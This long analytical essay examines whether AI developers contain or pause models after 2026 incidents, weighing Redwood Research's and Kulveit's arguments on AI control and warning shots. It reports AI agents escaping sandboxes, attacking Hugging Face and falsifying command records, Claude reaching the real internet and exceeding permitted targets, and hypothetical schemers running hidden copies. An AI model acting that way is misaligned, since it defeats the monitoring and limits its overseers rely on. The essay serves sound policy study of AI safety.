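Competitors can accept that a report is accurate and still doubt that it applies to their own models, which were trained differently. The evidence on how far different developers' models share faults is mixed enough that a company can believe whichever conclusion suits it.

Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* predicts that catching a model secretly working against its developer would persuade people more than most other evidence. Suppose researchers convince a model that its monitoring is always off on Sundays, and it tries to escape whenever it thinks it is Sunday. That is alarming, but a sceptic can reply that the researchers' manipulation produced the behaviour. A sceptic could less easily say this about a model that tries to escape during ordinary work.

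Rivals may also suspect the developer's motives. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it, and new rules might hurt smaller competitors more than the developer. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and "regulatory capture" (shaping regulation for one's own benefit). An embarrassing disclosure is more credible. OpenAI had little to gain from announcing that it had lost track of its own agents, and it let METR and Redwood examine part of what happened.

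### Would a developer give up a model it had caught?

The developer that catches its model trying to escape may not slow down either, as Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*

Suppose a monitor stops a model as it tries to copy itself to an outside server, and the safety team wants to shut the model down. A colleague replies that one strange action proves little, that the model may have been acting out a story from its training data, and that the safeguards worked. Meanwhile, the model is doing much of the company's research, and rivals will not stop because of one incident at another company. If this reply can persuade the company that has all the logs, it will more easily persuade a competitor that has only read the announcement.

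Redwood Research points out that a responsible developer could keep using a model it knows is scheming if the model's work would greatly reduce the danger from other AI systems. Fear of careless rivals therefore gives a developer a reason to ignore its own evidence of scheming, and that reason looks stronger the more dangerous it thinks those rivals are.

The same post gives a rough estimate of the risk of carrying on after the first catch. The developer would be better at catching the next attempt, because it could patch the flaw the model had used and train its detectors on a real example. Carrying on with much the same precautions might then add only one to five times the risk the developer had already run. After between 10 and 1,000 caught attempts, it could probably train the behaviour away. These figures are guesses, and if the risk before the first catch was high, the added risk would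 be high too.

Redwood does not recommend this except in desperate circumstances. It says that, at a minimum, a company that finds a production model scheming should disclose it publicly and stop almost all use of all equally or more capable models. The company should resume only if independent experts conclude that using the model is the best way to reduce risk. The post expresses doubt that companies would be so responsible.

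OpenAI's conduct in July was better than Shlegeris's argument might suggest, but it did not meet that standard. The company disclosed its role the day after discovering it. It told Fortune that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and cut off researchers' access. It also paused some training but continued other research.

But this was a fairly easy test of the argument. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype, so it lost no customers by giving it up. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model that Nolan says also took part, would have been a much greater loss. There was also a victim outside the company, and the agents weren't schemers in Redwood's sense, since nobody found they had a lasting hidden aim. OpenAI could treat the attack as a training fault to repair, but it would be harder to know what to do with a model that had been deceiving its developer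 for months.

### Can containment hide the evidence?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks good containment could make the world less safe by preventing the incidents that would alarm people. His post *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* is about AI control, which means limiting and monitoring models that may be misaligned.

Kulveit expects that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, the rest of the world would have stopped it anyway, because governments, police forces and other institutions are hard to overthrow. Stopping it outside the company does more damage, but it also produces a warning shot, an incident bad enough to provoke serious action without being a catastrophe. If control prevents these moderate incidents but fails against the most capable systems, people may have no useful warning before the worst one. He compares control to a dam that holds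 back ordinary floods, so that people build houses by the river, and then bursts in an exceptional one.

Kulveit doubts that a blocked attempt would have the same effect. He expects the company to make a vague announcement that its safety systems had worked as designed. He also points to aviation, where known problems often led to regulation only after people had died. In his view, evidence that reaches a company's safety team but not the public may change very little.

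In his reply, Greenblatt takes the concern seriously but doubts that it makes control harmful overall. He would be surprised if the best way to gather evidence of misalignment were to avoid looking for it, let the AI succeed and hope that the damage provoked a larger reaction.

Greenblatt's main reason is that a capable AI seeking power would mostly avoid spectacular actions. It might secretly run an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers, or sabotage safety research, and nobody outside would see either. Without control, the company might not catch them, and news that an AI had launched a hidden copy would probably cause little more alarm than news that it had tried to. Greenblatt thinks an escape is the only case where getting further before being stopped could provoke a much stronger reaction. Even then, he expects a strategic AI to wait until it had a plausible chance of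 winning, and a visible attack at that point might come too late to serve as a warning.

Kulveit expects real systems to be clumsier than this and the incidents to range fairly smoothly from small to catastrophic. His example is Sydney, the chatbot persona Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in 2023. It unnerved some users, which better control would have prevented. Greenblatt doubts that Sydney did much to provoke a response from society. Kulveit also asks whether any company would shut down after catching a model launching a hidden copy of itself, which is close to Shlegeris's worry.

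The events of summer 2026 give each of them some support. The attack on Hugging Face was much like the warning shot Kulveit has in mind, because it did limited damage to a real victim and an outside company detected it first. Anthropic's experience also suggests that real incidents move people more than test results do. The company says it had already described the two main alignment faults behind its incidents in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It stopped its hacking tests only when it found that Claude might have reached the real internet. That discovery also exposed a fault in the testing setup, so the alignment evidence was not the only reason to stop.

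But nobody would have known about Anthropic's incidents if the company hadn't kept records and searched them. By 30 July it had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The most disturbing details of the Hugging Face attack also came from the agents' transcripts, not from the damage. This supports Greenblatt's view, because keeping and reading such records is a large part of control.

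A developer can block an attempt and still publish the transcript, so Kulveit's argument is strongest against a developer that blocks attempts and keeps quiet about them. If OpenAI's sandbox had held and the company had released the same messages between agents, the public would probably have reacted less, though no one can say by how much. Leaving models less contained so that the public sees more incidents would be dangerous, since nobody can choose how large the next one will be. Kulveit says he does not want anyone to create warning shots deliberately.

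### What Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July clearly prompted its rival Anthropic to examine its own models. Anthropic wrote that it began its review "in response to this incident". Two days after the announcement, it started searching 141,006 test runs for the same kind of failure, a model reaching the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Its three incidents came from six of those runs.

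Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews. Google may have done one privately, but the public learned of its own intrusions only through a newspaper, so Anthropic's openness evidently did not make disclosure standard practice.

A company can accept a rival's evidence and still treat its own case as different, as Anthropic did when it first interpreted its own incidents. In its July post, Anthropic wrote that Claude had used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. It also noted that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

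In its August post, a month after the earlier one, Anthropic gave more weight to alignment. It blamed operational security together with two alignment faults. Claude had explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and it had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Between the two posts, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately allowed internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain them. The timing suggests that AISI's report influenced Anthropic's view, but Anthropic does not say so.

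Anthropic also slowed some of its work by suspending hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models. Some of the reinforcement learning environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring at the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But OpenAI's evidence only led Anthropic to investigate, and it took these steps after finding incidents involving its own models. A rival that investigates and finds nothing, or prefers not to investigate, has much less reason to slow down.

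Some of the lessons may spread through the companies that test models. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. Before a test, the organisation should check that the task can be solved and have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond the permitted targets. Testing firms often work for several developers, so they could take the same precautions when testing rivals' models, without any agreement between the rivals. This would make testing safer but would hardly slow anyone's training.

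Other companies instead took the attack as a reason to make capable tools more widely available. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop and share open security tools. According to Platformer, the alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts this sort of response to larger disasters too. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might say that the danger came from the wrong people having AI, and that they should hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics.

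### The employees' letter and Amodei's change of view

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

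The open letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads this as preparation for later coordination. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they did not want a pause.

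The timing of the letter suggests but does not show that the Hugging Face attack prompted it. Nolan writes that the letter came in the wake of the breach, which appears to have caused widespread alarm, but that is a reporter's interpretation and not a signatory's explanation. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, guessed in the same article that many people felt a general unease with several causes.

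The letter is about AI systems that build other AI systems, not hacking, which also suggests that the concerns behind it predate the attack. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, more than a month before the attack, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Two OpenAI signatories quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also gave broader reasons. Leo Gao compared an "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear reaction, and Alex Zhao feared a race like the Manhattan Project.

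Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the letter's wording. A week would have been a short time to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand signatures across rival companies, though it is unclear from the sources when the drafting began. The attack probably made people readier to sign, but there is no good evidence that it led to the letter.

The evidence about Amodei is more direct, because he gave his reasons. In September he wrote that two things had convinced him that developers must improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. So the attack contributed to his change of view, by his own account, although he does not say whether either reason alone would have been enough.

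He already supported coordination. His company had wanted a way to pause since June, and he had signed the July letter. By September he had come to want progress to slow immediately. By then he also had to consider Anthropic's own incidents and METR's report, which he links to when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He warned against dismissing the attack as one company's failure and wrote that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them.

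Amodei was unusually receptive because he had warned about such risks for years. A chief executive who thought the risks exaggerated could have read the same reports and blamed OpenAI's security. Altman was more sceptical of slowing down before the summer, and Axios calls him a leading proponent of acceleration. It reports that he described the attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", but the attack had happened at his own company.

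Executives may keep going even if the evidence convinces them. Strong evidence can make a company willing to stop if its rivals do, when it would otherwise have raced regardless, but each company may still wait for another to stop first. The July signatories themselves blamed competitive pressure for this.

### What developers have to share

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to publish detailed accounts in 2026. If a developer prefers to disclose less, some of the same information could still come out through four other channels.

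| Channel | What the developer shares | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Information on weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities, by voluntary agreement | Other member companies |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, with a first report in 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
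| Published risk reports | The developer's own assessment of its models | Anyone |

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which its members signed in March 2025, is the only one of the four designed to let developers warn each other privately. No law requires a developer to join. The members at the time included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. A careful developer may most need to warn the rivals outside the Forum.

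SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes a legal duty to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. According to Platformer, the agents falsified records of the commands they had run, so the fourth kind might apply, but a company's lawyers could dispute that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

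SB 53 requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries matter for containment because a contained model may never be released to the public. But the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary, but that would come far too late for a rival a few months behind.

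The EU code gives signatories two days to first report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Meta refused to sign, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign the code. As in California, the reports go to officials, not competitors. Officials could warn other developers, but a report does not oblige any of them to contain a model or pause its training.

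Published risk reports reach competitors, but the developer has considerable control over their contents. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research disputed Google DeepMind's conclusion that its new Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. They argued that Google DeepMind's safety reports did not demonstrate a low risk of losing control.

Another Redwood post shows how a report can leave out what a rival would need to know. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers worry that training on this text could teach a model to hide its real reasons. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally trained on this text in some runs, and explained how it had tightened its systems. After reading Google's report on Gemini 4, Redwood's researchers could not tell whether Google was training on such text deliberately.

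## Should a developer hold back when its rivals do not?

Anthropic gave different answers to this question in 2023 and 2026. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised stronger protections as its models became more dangerous. If tests showed that a model was too risky, Anthropic would not release it until those protections were ready. Later versions kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals did.

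### The companies' own rules

Anthropic dropped a smaller promise before it changed the main one. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. By then, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's policy no longer included the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated.

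The larger change came with version 3 in February 2026, in which Anthropic recommends safety standards for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps this change. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that a developer that paused alone to put safety measures in place would leave the least careful companies to decide how fast the field moved, while the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

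An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
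| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these situations covers a careless rival close behind. In the first, the promise lasts only as long as the lead, so a company two months ahead has promised at most two months of delay. The promise also depends on clear evidence about models that rivals may be keeping secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and in that case it has not promised to wait.

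In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix does not require it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, which is a stronger claim than the current wording supports.

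The appendix may already apply. The nonprofit METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That is close to the second definition of a highly capable model, although the definition covers AI capabilities in general. According to Techkoll's AI-written summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the threshold for automated research, the first two promises now apply.

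Anthropic also has rules for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If it relies on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint most of the directors, must approve.

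These checks are needed because every developer can make the same argument. In the earlier example of five developers with a combined monthly risk of 9.6 per cent, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its system would lower the total by less than two percentage points. If all five continued for this reason, the risk would stay at 9.6 per cent.

OpenAI's rules have included a similar allowance for careless competitors since 2025. Sam Altman took a firmer position in September 2026, when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also wrote that the older frameworks had focused on releasing finished models. OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model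 much more capable.

### Was the unconditional promise worth keeping?

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for Anthropic's new policy, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that a company should set ambitious goals instead. The bloggers and analysts who objected worried more about the broken promise than the new goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, since he believed it was not going to keep its word anyway. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made trust harder to build between companies and with governments.

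Mowshowitz's second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Mowshowitz also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

A developer has a good strategic reason to make its restraint conditional. If Anthropic had to stop at a certain level of danger regardless of its rivals, a careless rival would then have the market to itself. If a company keeps competing with careless rivals but matches careful ones, its rivals have less to gain from carelessness. This works only if the companies can see one another's safeguards and at least one of them is willing to go first. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to slow down if every rival did the same.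 Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

Mowshowitz's objection is stronger when applied to future agreements. A rival that watched Anthropic abandon one promise under competitive pressure has reason to expect it to abandon the next. But if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic would never have kept the old promise, it would probably have broken it later instead, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Anthropic has also done more since then than its policy clearly requires.

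### What the companies held back in 2026

| When | Developer | What it held back | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Mythos, from most customers | Withheld release |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Pause |
| Summer | Anthropic | Hacking tests, and the riskier parts of reinforcement learning | Pause |
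| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pause |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld release |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Pause |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some new models | Withheld release |
| November | Anthropic | Internal use of one model, and use of each new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | Containment |

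Only the last row is containment in the strict sense, but the other measures still show how restraint can disadvantage a company whose rivals carry on.

#### Mythos

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Nobody outside the company can check this, but four months is longer than a typical lead over an American rival. Some of the loss must have been commercial rather than technical, because Anthropic could keep learning from Mythos while customers waited.

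Anthropic's sales don't suggest that holding back Mythos was a disaster. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 per cent over the previous quarter in the second quarter of 2026, when most customers still could not use Mythos. Growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, after the general release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown partly on unpopular Claude models and an impressive OpenAI model. Anthropic might have grown faster if it had sold Mythos from February, but it stayed at the frontier without doing so.

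The delay gave selected organisations time to use Mythos on their own software before everyone else had it, which probably helped large software makers much more than volunteer maintainers.

#### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI was unusually direct about its first pause, writing in a post that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own standards for developing and testing models internally (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes how the company shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

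That delay led to better monitoring and stronger barriers, but a few weeks of security work still left at least one serious gap. Lotz reports that in September an internal model got round OpenAI's safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and that the company delayed training again. But such gaps are hard to find without running a capable model against the defences, and OpenAI did notice this one and stop.

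OpenAI says the September pause had a real cost but has given no figure. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. The loss from cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was different, probably more in sales than in research. The cancellation protected customers from a model that overstepped its instructions.

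#### Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was not good enough by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

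Anthropic's waiting period lasts for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety, security and alignment work. Amodei wants a law that makes all frontier companies wait much longer.

Six weeks is a larger sacrifice if progress is accelerating. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, it makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 12. Tech Trenches gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to three times, which would make six weeks now equivalent to about eight to 18 weeks at the old pace. But Anthropic does not lose all of that progress, because its other research continues.

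#### What rivals released meanwhile

Google did not slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and claimed that the last, Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's rivals also carried on during its September pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before announcing its own delay, so it had new products to sell while its next training run was on hold. These releases don't show that rivals sped up because another company slowed down, since they must have begun work on most of these models well before the pauses. But apart from Anthropic's review of its own tests after the Hugging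 Face attack, there is little sign that one company's restraint made another hold back in 2026.

### How a pause can cost more than it gains

A pause sets a company back by the full length of the pause, but it delays the next dangerous level of capability by no more than the company's lead. Suppose a leader is two months ahead and pauses for one month. The capability arrives a month later, and the leader keeps a month of its lead. If it pauses for four months, the delay is only two months, because the rival gets there first, and the former leader is now two months behind. A pause by a company that is not leading does not delay the first arrival at all.

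A pause of c months by a company with a lead of L months delays the first arrival by min(c, L) months and the company's own arrival by c months. This assumes that the rival neither speeds up nor slows down in response, and that the pause stops all progress. Anthropic's pause stopped much less than that.

The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. On these figures, Anthropic delays its next model by 14 to 21 days for each day it delays dangerous capabilities.

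The figure is so low because pretraining is only one source of progress. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can improve their methods and run smaller experiments with the models they already have, then start the new run in January with a better plan. The resulting model may therefore be somewhat better than one started in November would have been. Amodei nevertheless called the delay "very substantial".

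Both descriptions can be right, since a six-week delay can matter a great deal to customers without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a new model would, hypothetically, have raised sales by 10 per cent, postponing it by six weeks would cost the company almost $800 million. Some customers might also sign up with a rival and stay there.

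The waiting period fares much better. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the median delay to an AI researcher as good as the best humans, which could fully automate AI research, would be about two weeks. For a later milestone, an AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work, the estimate is about four weeks. The second delay is probably longer because several generations of models have to wait, and each helps to build the next.

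Anthropic could still sell the new model at once during the waiting period, so the wait may cost it little revenue. But the wait would put its technical progress about two weeks behind by the first milestone, and a rival that had been less than two weeks behind would get there first. So the rule gives the world more time only if Anthropic is far enough ahead to keep its lead despite the delay, or if its rivals adopt the same rule. Lifland also thinks the wait would be useful practice, since companies may need longer waits later.

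### Time is not the only thing a pause buys

Amodei's main purpose in the six-week delay is to improve the new model's alignment and to have stronger defences in place before there are any weights to steal. Judging the delay by two or three days leaves this out.

Better security could buy more time than the direct delay. In the earlier example, with a rival three months behind, containment bought 3.9 months, but it would buy almost nothing if a thief copied the model on the first day. If six weeks of security work cut the chance of that theft from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, it would save a tenth of 3.9 months on average, or about 12 days. Both probabilities are invented, but even a modest improvement in security could gain more than the two or three days from starting later.

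The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on how the developer uses it. Six weeks spent improving a model's containment can still help after rivals have caught up, but a company that stops for six weeks with no plan for the time gains only the few days.

### Setting an example

Amodei argues that a careful company can also change how its rivals behave. In his account, the company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and reputation then pushes other companies to adopt it. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and insists that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

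His best example comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he doesn't say how many cases there were, but the mechanism is believable because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety.

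There is also some outside evidence that a voluntary rule can spread to rivals and end up in law. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies after Anthropic published its first, and Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with getting both companies to develop them. Such frameworks later became part of California's SB 53.

But the companies copied the practice of having a safety policy more readily than they copied its strictness. OpenAI added its clause on competitors in 2025, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in 2026. In a post the same day, quoted by The Indian Express, Anthropic admitted that some parts of its plan to influence the industry had worked and others had not. Competitive pressure makes a pause harder to copy than a document or a testing method, because a six-week delay sets a company back in the race and the others do not.

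Amodei also acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, which has more power to influence others, but that a leader accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the added influence isn't worth the acceleration. Anthropic's success pushes rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. He points out that Amodei accepts the approach still works, though less well, for a company that isn't leading. A company could therefore give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

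Mowshowitz also worries about what rivals learn from recruits. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring much about it, and the company that lost the candidate may then copy the wrong thing. He still thinks the effect is usually good.

Holding back also gives a company's warnings more weight. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished its first Claude chatbot and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. According to TIME, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but many people working on AI safety took it as proof that the company meant what it said. Amodei thought the decision had probably been right, though "not totally clear-cut".

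Acting alone, Anthropic delayed the arrival of popular chatbots by at most a few months and could not control what came next. But Amodei's warnings to the Senate in 2023 carried more weight with safety researchers because he had already given up a fortune. Anthropic later lost some of this credibility by withdrawing its promise.

### Can outsiders tell that a company has paused?

A pause sets an example only if others believe it happened. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. A rival might suspect that the training run was going to be late anyway.

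The claim has some independent support. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it put off a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. But the prospectus cannot show how long the delay would have lasted without the safety work.

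The 14-day wait is harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has not said whether anyone will monitor it or record which experiments used a new model. Anthropic also draws the line between capabilities research, which it forbids for the two weeks, and safety research, which it allows. Some work is both, so an engineer who uses the new model to make training more stable might describe the project either way.

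An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with almost as much access as an employee, could inspect the records of these experiments. Between August and October, METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, so this kind of access is feasible. An inspection would also let Anthropic show its rivals that it had kept its own rule.

Investors have less reason to care about a rule of this kind unless it costs them money. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence about the pause because, according to Tech Trenches, many funds had to buy the shares that day when the company joined several stock indexes. Still, it suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to cost very much.

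### What competition does to a careful company

A longer pause would be harder to sustain. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Hürriyet Daily News reports. It has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it has a new model to sell. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement, the process that the waiting period slows, as essential to keeping up with its rivals.

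Anthropic's legal structure gives safety some protection, because its board must balance profit against a public purpose. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could dissolve the trust that appoints most of the board. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gives the example of a dispute over whether to delay a model by a couple of months for extra tests. Founders and employees could then side against the trust. Employees own shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so they could lose a great deal if a delay lowered the share price.

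Falling well behind can harm a careful company's safety work as well as its profits, because it has less money for safety research and less influence over others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes a related point, arguing that competition helps to prevent power from collecting in too few hands. If the only careful company dropped out, the remaining companies would hold more of that power.

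But this argument doesn't justify rejecting every delay. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and OpenAI paused twice, and both companies stayed at the frontier. Holding back for a few weeks is unlikely to reduce a company's influence much, though a year without new models almost certainly would when rivals are only a few months behind.

### Being the one that does the harm

A developer may also have reason to hold back simply because it should not release a model it believes is dangerous. Anthropic's older rule was close to this principle, because it limited the risk from the company's own models. The new policy gives more weight to whether a model's benefits to the world outweigh its harms, taking other developers into account.

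Holding back a misaligned model can delay or reduce harm, despite the usual objection that refusing changes nothing if a rival will do the same harm anyway. The developer knows about the fault in its own model but can only guess whether a rival's model has one. In the arrival calculation, if the leader holds back and a rival three months behind has an even chance of sharing the fault, the expected time until the first harm is 7.5 months, compared with no delay if the leader releases its model today. Where risks build up month by month, the leader's model would add to the danger even after the rival released its own.

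The case for containing a known misaligned model is therefore much stronger than the case for a long pause in training. Containment, while it works, prevents the developer's own model from doing harm, and the developer can still do other research and sell older models. If it has a lead, it can add a waiting period or a short delay for security work without giving up much. A careful developer should be far more reluctant to stop training for many months while its rivals continue, because they would get most of the benefit of the delay.

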